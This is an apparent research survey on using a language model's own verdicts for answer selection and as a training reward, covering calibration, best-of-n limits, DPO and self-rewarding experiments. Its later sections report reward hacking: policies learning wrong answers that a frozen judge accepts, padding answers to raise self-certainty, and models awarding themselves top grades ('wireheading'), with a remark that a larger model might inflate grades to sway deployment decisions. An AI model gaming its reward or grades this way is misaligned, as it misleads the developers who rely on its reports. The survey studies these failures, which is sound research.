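If scores are calibrated within each question, the highest-scoring answer is as likely to be correct as its score indicates, no matter how many candidates are compared. But this calibration doesn't raise the limit on accuracy. In the yes/no example, the calibrated scores would be 0.63 for accepted answers and 0.10 for rejected ones, and accuracy would still level off at 63 percent.

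Calibration within questions is also much harder than ordinary calibration, because the judge's scores have to reflect how reliable the model is on each question. Recalibrating with a single function can't achieve this, since it maps every 0.8 to the same number. It can lower a winning answer's score from 0.8 to 0.63, but that correction is right only for best-of-16 on this mix of questions.

Kim and colleagues measured calibration after selection by computing ECE and the Brier score on the winners alone. Their verifier, which reads all the candidates together, was better calibrated on its winners than verifiers that read one answer at a time were on theirs. This fits the example, because one of the verifier's inputs is the share of candidates that agree on a final answer, and disagreement is a sign that a question is hard. They trained the verifier with known answers and tested it only on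 mathematics, so the result doesn't show that P(True) would stay calibrated. The version of P(True) that shows the judge several sampled answers might give it some of the same information.

The ceiling may also apply less strictly when a verifier reads the candidates together, because its derivation assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. On the AMC12 competition problems, going from 16 candidates to 64 raised accuracy by 4.7 points for the verifiers that read whole groups and by 2.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored each answer separately.

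### Smaller searches and softer selection

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller *n*. A developer with some labelled questions can sample 64 answers to each, score them once, and draw smaller groups from this pool to estimate the accuracy at every *n* up to 64. If accuracy is highest at *n* = 7, the program should sample 7 answers to each question.

Another way to use fewer samples is to draw one answer at a time and return the first whose score passes a threshold. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the ROC curve is concave, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. With the yes/no judge, it reaches 63 percent with an average of 1/0.38 = 2.6 samples, while best-of-8 reaches 62 percent. But its accuracy has the same ceiling, the number of samples varies from question to question, and it is hard to run in parallel.

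Softer selection helps when the judge's highest scores are less reliable than its other high scores. Besides raising the selection temperature, the program can first discard answers that few samples agree on and then return the highest-scoring answer among the rest. Halder and Pehlevan mention this as a way to stabilise selection. It would remove the deceptive 1.4 percent of answers in the earlier example if those answers were all different, but it would also remove a correct answer that the model rarely finds.

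*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses selection that has to stay close to what the model normally writes. The paper divides each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, and caps the average ratio. In the yes/no example, returning only accepted answers makes each of them 2.6 times as likely as before, which violates any cap below 2.6. One of the paper's methods therefore returns some rejected answers when the cap is tight.

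The paper then compares each method with the best selection the cap allows, made with perfect knowledge of which answers are correct. As the cap loosens, the gap first widens because perfect knowledge becomes more useful. It may then narrow if the judge is accurate enough, and finally it stops changing. The judge's contribution depends on the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a loose cap, the paper's formula gives a gap of 0.37 for the yes/no judge, which matches the 63 percent ceiling (1 − 0.37 = 0.63).

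### Checking the answers that rank highest

Unlike these remedies, a separate check gives the program new information about which answers are correct. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) use a tool such as a code interpreter to remove answers with faulty calculations before the judge scores the rest. They prove for a simple case that accepting fewer wrong answers raises best-of-n accuracy for every *n* above 1. If a tool removed half of the wrong answers that the yes/no judge accepts and none of the correct ones, the ceiling would rise from 63 to 77 percent. On the MATH problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with tool checks and repeated sampling outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one.

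When a check is reliable but expensive, such as running a program on a long series of tests, the score can decide which answers are worth checking. The program returns an answer only if it passes, so a misleading score wastes money but doesn't produce a wrong answer. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the cheapest policy. If $h$ is the probability that an answer with a given score passes, the program should check it when $h$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ that solves

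$$c_{\text{check}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h-\tau,\,0)\big]=\tau\,c_{\text{sample}}$$

where $c_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of a check and $c_{\text{sample}}$ is the cost of sampling and scoring an answer. In the yes/no example, let a check cost ten times as much as a sample. The threshold is then 0.5, so the program should check accepted answers, which pass 63 percent of the time, and skip rejected ones. Finding a correct answer costs as much as 20 samples on average, against about 37 if the program checked everything.

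Because $h$ is unknown in practice, Dughmi and colleagues sample progressively larger batches and check a limited number of the highest-ranked answers after each, until one passes. They prove that the average cost is at most 154 times that of the cheapest policy, provided that answers with higher scores are never less likely to pass. This is the same condition that makes the ROC curve concave. The guarantee is loose, but in experiments the method cost 2.9 times less on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming problems than the cheapest fixed numbers of samples and checks that always found a correct answer. These results cover only problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct. On other problems the search would never end, so a real system also needs a limit at which it gives up.

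## Making the model's own verdict the training reward

Best-of-n samples and scores new candidates for every question. Training on the scores does the sampling and scoring in advance, so that the model is more likely to write a high-scoring answer on the first attempt. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this as sharpening the model, and points out that sharpening can't create information the model doesn't already have. Any gain has to come from the model judging answers better than it writes them.

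### The objective and its solution

The usual objective is the expected verdict minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's verdict on answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the verdicts are fixed, the objective has an exact solution, which He and colleagues use in their analysis:

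$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge prefers the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the solution is:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
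| Judge's score | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| exp(score/β) | 245 | 1,808 |
| Starting probability × exp(score/β) | 147 | 723 |
| Probability after training | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The average score rises from 0.63 to 0.72, while accuracy falls from 60 to 17 percent. The judge hasn't changed and still gives the two answers 0.55 and 0.75. A developer who tracked only the reward would think training was going well.

The size of the penalty determines how much damage the judge's mistake does:

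| β | Probability of the right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

In practice the penalty is often tiny or absent. He et al. used none in their default runs. When they added one with β = 0.005 to a run that used majority voting as the reward, it delayed the collapse in accuracy by only about 40 steps. Under the formula, even a score gap of 0.2 at that β multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{40}$, which is more than $10^{17}$. This may explain why the delay was so short. A penalty this weak hardly affects where training ends up, so the final model depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

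Only the differences between scores on the same question matter. Adding 0.2 to both scores in the example would change only $Z(x)$, so a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm here. Using the logarithm of the score as the reward, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, would change the differences, and the right answer's probability would fall to 0.06 instead of 0.17.

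By this formula, training with β = $T$ gives the same distribution as the softer selection described earlier at temperature $T$, provided the number of candidates is very large. For the yes/no judge in the best-of-n example, a very small β leaves only accepted answers, 63 percent of which are correct. So on any one question, this solution has the same accuracy limit as best-of-n.

Unlike selection, training on one question can change the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained a small model on six mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy, meaning sharply peaked token probabilities. On all six, the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, yet the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The researchers had selected those two problems, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that the formula misses effects between questions because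 it treats each one separately. The formula also describes an end point that real training only approaches, and it assumes that the judge stays the same.

### Three arrangements for the judge

Developers can supply the verdict in three ways:

- A frozen judge keeps its weights throughout training. It is often a copy of the starting model.
- A current judge uses the policy's latest weights to score each batch of answers. The program treats the scores as plain numbers and ignores the fact that changing the weights would change them.
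- A written grade is part of the policy's own output. The policy writes an answer and then a verdict on it, and training reinforces both.

The difference is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights. Suppose the same weights $\theta$ both write the answers and judge them. Leaving aside the penalty, the gradient of the expected verdict has two parts:

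$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(x,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{changes the answers}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,r_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{changes the verdict}}$$

The answer part makes high-scoring answers more probable. The verdict part raises the scores of the answers the policy already writes, whether or not they are correct.

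Raising the verdicts is often an easier way to increase the reward than changing the answers. Suppose the scores in the example with two answers are P(True). Increasing the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's by a small amount δ raises the average score by 0.048δ. Increasing the logit of "True" relative to "False" by δ on both answers raises it by 0.22δ, over four times as much. Changing the verdicts can also bring the average to 1, while changing the answers can't bring it above 0.75, the higher of the judge's two scores.

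The verdict part is zero with a frozen judge because the judge's scores don't depend on the weights being trained. It exists with a current judge, but the program leaves it out.

A written grade brings the verdict part back, even though the program never differentiates the score. Suppose the policy writes a verdict $v$ after its answer and gets a reward $g(v)$ of 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". Averaged over the possible verdicts, the gradient from the verdict token is

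$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y)\,g(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y)=\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\text{True}\mid x,y)$$

Rewarding a model for writing "True" as the verdict on its own answer trains it along the gradient of P(True), the probability that it writes "True". Each time it does so, it becomes more likely to write "True" again, so it can learn to approve every answer. A developer can prevent this by excluding the verdict tokens from the update, so that the current model still judges its answers but isn't trained on the verdicts it writes. Alternatively, the developer can reward the verdict separately for accuracy, as in *Trust, But Verify* (2025), where a rule-based checker supplies the correct verdict.

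| Arrangement | Gradient changes the answers | Gradient includes the verdict part | Verdict on the same answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | Yes | No | No |
| Current judge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written grade | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column differs for the current judge because its weights are also the policy's weights. If $g$ is the answer part of the gradient and the program takes a step of size $\eta$ in that direction, the verdict on any answer $y'$ changes by approximately

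$$\Delta r(x,y')\approx\eta\;g\cdot\nabla_\theta\,r_\theta(x,y')$$

This is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, and there is no reason to expect them to be. If training makes the policy more likely to name James Monroe as the third president, it changes weights that probably also affect whether the model judges that answer to be true. The verdict may then rise without any gain in correctness, which is grade inflation. The verdicts could also become more accurate, for example if the policy gets better at arithmetic that the judge also needs.

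A frozen judge avoids this drift but can't improve, and the policy may eventually become more capable than the judge. Training also selects for answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of the starting model's wrong answers. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.5, the solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by $e^2$, or 7.4, before rescaling. The judge's verdict on each answer stays the same, but it now accepts 45 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers.

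### A small frozen judge in 2023

In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained FLAN-T5-Large, a 780-million-parameter model, on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. For reasoning tasks, they prompted the frozen copy with "Is the answer to the question correct?" and converted its reply into a reward of 1 or 0. For translations and summaries, the frozen copy gave a grade from 1 to 10. They used these written verdicts, not the probabilities behind them. They also penalised the model being trained for moving away from the starting model.

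Pang and colleagues argued for the method on the grounds that judging is easier than writing. In one test, models had to write a sentence using given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The smaller models were about 15 percent more accurate at judging whether their sentences met this requirement than at writing sentences that did. But this comparison makes the judge look better than it is. If only 30 percent of the sentences are good, a judge that rejects all of them is right 70 percent of the time. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the sentences affects the judge's accuracy, and call the test preliminary.

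On 12 difficult reasoning tasks, training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points over the starting model's direct answers. The results for five of the tasks, in percent, show how uneven the gain was:

| Task | Starting model | Majority vote over three samples | Trained on own verdicts | Trained on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 35.2 | 28.4 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
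| Counting objects | 31.9 | 29.2 | 35.4 | 42.6 |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 43.6 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 72.2 |
| Sports understanding | 53.2 | 60.4 | 53.5 | 68.8 |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 12.4 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

Web of Lies consists of yes-or-no questions, so the 9-point gain took the model from below chance to slightly above it. Training on known answers did much better on four of these tasks. When Pang and colleagues trained a model on five tasks and tested it on five others, average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

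The method also worked outside reasoning. On translation, the average BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, rose from 0.82 to 0.86, even though the self-evaluations agreed only weakly with standard quality measures. For a larger model in the same family, the correlations were between 0.16 and 0.29 on translation and summaries. A weak judge can therefore still be useful for training, at least for a while. Pang and colleagues left open whether the starting model would remain a good enough judge as the model being trained improved.

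### Turning verdicts into pairs

Another approach uses verdicts to build pairs of better and worse answers. The best-known example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), from Meta. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* that Meta's model produced the preference data by acting as a judge, and that training on this data significantly improved its benchmark results.

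The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which follows from the solution above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Let $u_\theta(y)$ be the first term, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$. DPO can then train the policy directly on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

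$$-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w)-u_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

This formula uses only the order of the judge's scores, so a pair scored 0.75 and 0.55 has the same effect as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01. The judge therefore has to rank answers to the same question correctly but doesn't have to be calibrated. The drawback is that a nearly arbitrary preference counts as much as a clear one.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them by P(True), and paired each of the top responses with each of the rest to form preference pairs for DPO. If the top 3 of 10 responses are preferred, this gives 21 pairs, minus any with equal scores. Because they scored the responses before DPO training, the scores didn't change as the policy learned.

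A biography contains many claims, some true and some false, so one verdict on the whole text would be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims and turn each claim into a question. The Llama model judged the claims one at a time, and the average P(True) was the biography's score.

They found that the models were overconfident in their verdicts, and so added a step called self-knowledge tuning before building the pairs. For each question with a known answer, they sampled several answers from the model, and a separate language model checked whether each one meant the same as the known answer. They then trained the judge to prefer the correct label $v_+$ ("A" for true or "B" for false) over the incorrect one $v_-$, by minimising

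$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\phi(v_+\mid q,a)-\log\pi_\phi(v_-\mid q,a)\big)$$

The difference in the brackets is the logit gap between the two labels. For a correct answer, $\sigma$ of that gap is P(True) normalized over the two labels, so tuning pushes P(True) towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the model gave the same answer several times, all the copies stayed in the data, which helped calibration by reflecting the model's confidence in that answer.

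With tuned verdicts, the full method raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by roughly 13 percent. Compared with untuned verdicts, tuned verdicts raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions by 12 percent, and the share of correct facts in biographies by about 4 percent. The full method's total improvement on biographies was also about 4 percent, so the untuned verdicts seem to have contributed little there.

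The verdicts used to rank the responses relied solely on the model's internal knowledge, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a whole. But the tuning used about 82,000 prompts with known answers, and GPT-3.5 prepared the biographies for judging. The results therefore support training a judge on labelled answers and then using it elsewhere more than they support training without labels.

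### Rewarding puzzles with a yes or no

Countdown is a number puzzle that suits self-judgment well, because its solutions are much easier to check than to find. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 17, one solution is 3 × 4 + 5.

Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge saw only the final expression, so the policy couldn't influence it with a persuasive explanation, and it replied "correct" or "incorrect". They tried four prompts for the judge, and early in training it rejected almost all wrong answers with each of them. Later, with three of the prompts, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the self-reward diverged from the true reward. Because the judge was frozen, the divergence was due entirely to changes in the policy's answers.

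The fourth prompt was more explicit and worked throughout training. With it, performance improved by about 20 percent, about as much as with a program that checked the answers exactly. However, Simonds and colleagues had refined the prompts several times so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers. That requires known answers or a reliable checker, and the method is most attractive where neither exists.

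They also tried simple integration problems. The judge misjudged about 10 percent of correct answers and about 10 percent of wrong ones, and the policy still improved. This is plausible, since a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, which could in principle raise accuracy on a question from 50 to 90 percent. But the judge gradually accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, as the formula predicts.

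On harder problems from the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, the trained model scored 43 percent and GPT-4o scored 42. The exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means little. Progress then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the frozen judge and suggest updating it along with the policy. In another run, they used GPT-4o instead to judge a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 50 to 67 percent even though GPT-4o was worse at solving the problems than the model it judged.

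He and colleagues ran a similar Countdown experiment with two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 training puzzles. They compared three rewards: the model's own verdict (which they call self-verification), an entropy reward, and the true result from a program. The entropy reward was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so it favored answers that already had high probability under the model. Both models became much more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward.

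The prompt for self-verification tells the model to check that the expression is valid, uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The model then writes "True" or "False" in a box, so the reward is a written yes-or-no verdict, not P(True). Most likely, this verdict trained the policy, while the ground-truth scoring function supplied the comparison reward and the measurements. The paper mentions using the scoring function for "reward score computation", which could suggest that it supplied the self-verification reward too. But then that reward could never have been wrong, and He and colleagues track it separately and measure how often it agrees with the truth. Their description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the judge was frozen or used the current weights.

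He and colleagues use "reward accuracy" to mean the agreement between the verdict and the truth. It fell around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. They interpret the fall as the policy trying to exploit the judge, and the recovery as a sign that the policy was really learning to solve the puzzles.

The recovery is weaker evidence of a better judge than it seems, because reward accuracy can rise simply because the policy gives more correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 30 percent of wrong ones. If 20 percent of the policy's answers are correct, reward accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If 60 percent are correct, it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, an increase of 0.24 with no change in the judge. A value just above 0.5 is also unimpressive, since a judge that accepts every answer reaches 0.5 when half of them are correct.

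The better evidence is that the true reward kept rising throughout training. He and colleagues used group-relative training, in which the policy would learn nothing if the judge accepted every answer. So the verdicts must still have separated some correct answers from wrong ones.

### Whether the model's own verdict is an external reward

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers. They contrast it with intrinsic rewards such as entropy and majority voting, which come from the model itself. They argue that external rewards can keep improving a model because the checker stays reliable, as a compiler does when programs become more sophisticated.

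That argument doesn't cover this experiment, because the self-verification reward relied on a language model's written verdict instead of a program's check of the arithmetic, and the verdict could be wrong. Its reliability also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with the detailed prompt described above but failed with a shorter one adapted from Simonds and colleagues. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, improving from above 60 percent accuracy to over 80. An arithmetic checker wouldn't depend on the prompt's wording or on how well a model follows instructions.

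The label also conflicts with He and colleagues' own definition of intrinsic rewards as those "generated solely by the model itself". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "self-reward" for feedback that a policy gives itself without additional rules or external models. That term fits the Countdown verdicts well. The puzzle's rules come from outside the model, but the model decides whether an answer satisfies them.

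A verdict still differs from an entropy reward because it doesn't have to follow the model's existing preferences. He and colleagues' theory of why intrinsic rewards amplify those preferences applies most directly to rewards that are higher for answers the model is more likely to write. When they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with the entropy reward, training changed whether its most likely answer was correct on only 3 of them. With a verdict as the reward, a model that usually writes a wrong expression may check it, notice that it misses the target, and learn to write a different one. In the example with two answers, the verdict also reversed the model's preference, but the answer the model had preferred was correct.

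According to He and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used the outcomes of self-verification as training rewards, though its implementation differed from theirs.

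## Whether this training spoils the verdicts

The claim that training a model on its own verdicts damages calibration can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

- Overrated answers: the judge hasn't changed, but its verdicts on the trained policy's answers are too high. To test this, have the original model judge the new answers, and compare its average verdict with the fraction that are correct.
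- Shifted verdicts: the judge gives different verdicts on answers that haven't changed. To test this, save a set of answers before training and have the model judge that set again afterwards.
- Worse ranking: correct answers in the saved set beat wrong answers to the same question less often than before. The test is the within-question AUROC on that set, before and after.

Suppose a developer runs these tests on a model trained on its own P(True) and gets these made-up figures:

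| | Saved answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average P(True) from the original model | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average P(True) from the trained model | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The trained model gives its own new answers an average of 0.85, which is 0.30 too high. Half of the error comes from the answers, since even the original model overrates them by 0.15. The other half comes from the judge, whose verdicts rose by 0.15 on both sets. A developer who saw only the 0.85 and the 0.55 couldn't tell the two causes apart, and none of these averages reveals whether the ranking got worse. (If the prompt shows the judge other samples for comparison, the developer has to save those too. Otherwise the verdicts could change just because the samples did.)

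### Answers that an unchanged judge overrates

Simonds and colleagues' frozen judge has already shown that a policy can learn to write wrong answers that an unchanged judge accepts. How far the average verdict exceeds accuracy depends on a few quantities. Suppose a share $a$ of the policy's answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share $T$ of the correct answers and a share $F$ of the wrong ones. The excess is

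$$aT+(1-a)F-a=(1-a)F-a(1-T)$$

Accepted wrong answers raise the average verdict above accuracy, and rejected correct answers lower it. The average can therefore exceed accuracy by at most $(1-a)F$, where $a$ is accuracy and $F$ is the fraction of wrong answers accepted. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this excess for Qwen3-1.7B judging its own programs before any training on the verdicts. The model solved 30.1 percent of the problems and accepted 44.5 percent of its wrong programs, so the excess could be at most 0.31, and it was 0.275.

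The study then trained models on their own verdicts. Over five rounds with Qwen3-4B, the judge's score stayed near 0.9, while accuracy on 128 held-out questions rose by only 0.024, with an uncertainty of 0.035. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more weakly. It started as a stricter judge, accepting 13 percent of its own wrong answers compared with 65 percent for Qwen3-4B, so the policy had fewer of the judge's mistakes to exploit.

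A control run used the same data and training algorithm, DPO, but rewarded answers that matched the known answer. In that run, the gap between the judge's score and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, whereas rewarding the verdict raised the judge's score by 0.14. So the inflation came from rewarding the verdict, not from training as such. The control is less convincing about accuracy, which rose by 0.03, hardly more than the 0.024 that counted as flat in the five-round runs.

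These scores came from the model's own verdicts, which could have shifted during training. But independent judges that the training did not change also gave inflated scores to the Qwen3-4B policy's answers, so at least part of the inflation came from the answers themselves.

Self-certainty can fail in the same way. In one run of Intuitor, the training method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty reward. Around the 100th update, the policy learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Because the scorer never changed, this is a clear case of the scorer overrating answers.

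When the current model computed the score, the policy didn't learn this trick and training remained stable. The study concludes that updating the scorer prevents exploitation. That may be too strong, because the main runs on small models lasted only 58 steps. In longer runs by He and colleagues, self-certainty computed by the current model also degraded, though more slowly than most alternatives.

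Overrating isn't inevitable over a short run with a strong judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on verdicts from a separate frozen judge with about 26 billion parameters. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. On the 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, and the gap between its verdicts and the truth stayed stable. The ECE was 0.141 when they instead used the label probabilities of the judge's underlying language model, a method close to reading P(True).

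On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average verdict was 0.28 and accuracy was 0.17. This gap could have appeared without any training, because a judge calibrated on an ordinary mix of problems tends to overrate answers to problems chosen for being hard. The same happened in the best-of-n example, where an answer with a verdict of 0.8 was less likely to be correct if the question was hard. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

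### When the model writes its own grade

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the arrangement with the strongest incentive to inflate grades, in which a model grades itself and receives that grade as its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding at the task. The model can do this by always giving itself the top grade.

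Their theoretical result makes the incentive precise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the top grade is always available, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per round on average. If $\gamma$ is the weight on each later round relative to the one before, always inflating is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Doing honest work for one round and then behaving optimally is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

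$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that a perfect reward is always available. The result also describes only the best policy. The experiments test whether a given amount of training will find it.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three conditions, shown here with the results for summarization. Inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy.

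| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reward | No | Measured accuracy | – |
| Grade ignored | Yes | Measured accuracy | About 0.55 |
| Grade as reward | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

The last two conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade sets the reward, so the 0.37 difference between them is the best estimate of the effect of rewarding the grade.

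Part of that difference probably reflects worse summaries. Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.05 when its own grade was the reward and about 0.20 with the outside reward. If accuracy was also 0.20 when the grade was ignored, the average grade was about 0.97 when it was the reward and about 0.75 when it was ignored. The higher grade would then account for 0.22 of the difference and the lower accuracy for 0.15.

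The 0.55 is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries by ROUGE, which counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference. Good summaries use different words, so even an excellent one rarely scores near 1. If a good summary gets a ROUGE of 0.3 and the model gives it a fair grade of 0.9, the calculated inflation is 0.6. Africa and Ting call the 0.55 baseline overconfidence, but much of it could be a mismatch between the two scales. On the other two tasks, where answers are simply right or wrong, inflation was near zero or negative when the grade was ignored.

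The mismatch also makes the tasks harder to compare. With the grade as reward, inflation was about 0.20 on film reviews and 0.92 on summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed reward more attractive. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classified 80 percent of reviews correctly and always gave itself the top grade would have an inflation of 0.20, although its grades would be as uninformative as those for the summaries.

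Llama and Mistral both inflated their grades when the grade was the reward. Llama mostly stopped doing the task, but Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. This result is weak evidence for that, since the grade alone set the reward. Mistral may simply not have lost its arithmetic ability within 500 rounds.

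The experiment doesn't show whether the model's underlying judgment changed. The grade was part of the output being trained, so training directly pushed the policy towards writing high numbers, whether or not anything else changed. Grades that are nearly all at the top can't be used to rank answers, but the model might still separate right from wrong if asked for P(True) in a fresh prompt. Africa and Ting didn't measure P(True) on held-out answers. The result is a good reason to keep verdict tokens out of the training update, but it's weak evidence about arrangements that already do so. Africa and Ting also warn that a larger model might avoid inflating its grades or inflate them more subtly. It might even inflate grades that don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it.

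### Collapse under voting and certainty rewards

He et al. ran the most thorough study of what happens when a model trains for a long time on signals from its own outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with majority voting as the reward. At first the model did as well as or better than one trained on the known answers on three competition sets. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising.

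The same rise and fall occurred with self-certainty, with two rewards based on entropy, and with the probability of the whole response. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the number of samples per problem. Training eventually failed under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

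The rewards failed in different ways. The probability reward, which penalises length, made responses too short. The entropy rewards produced repetitive text, whose tokens are easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

He and colleagues also prove a theorem about majority voting. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the answer that won the first vote. If training ran all the way to the solution of the usual objective in each round, with the current policy as the starting point, $p$ would become

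$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40 percent would rise to 64, 83, 93 and then 97 percent over four rounds. The theorem applies when the same answer wins every vote and its probability increases in every round. The policy then converges to giving only this answer, and the combined probability of all the others shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round.

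Those assumptions aren't quite enough, because a probability can increase forever and still level off at, say, 0.6. The stated rate holds if every round runs to the full solution, but this training takes a single gradient step per round. The theorem is best read as describing where the reward pushes the policy.

The theorem also doesn't explain the collapse. If the first winner always remained the winner, the model's accuracy would level off at that of the first majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. But several models reached collapse, which He and colleagues define as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards agree with the truth. Those models must have lost correct answers that had been winning the vote, so the theorem's assumption of a stable majority must have failed. The likely cause is that training on one problem changes the answers to others,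 an effect the theorem leaves out.

The effect of training set size fits this explanation. In runs of 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, it remained stable even when He and colleagues chose problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on two competition sets still rose. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference between such small values is modest evidence for their suggestion, given how sharply the outcomes differed.

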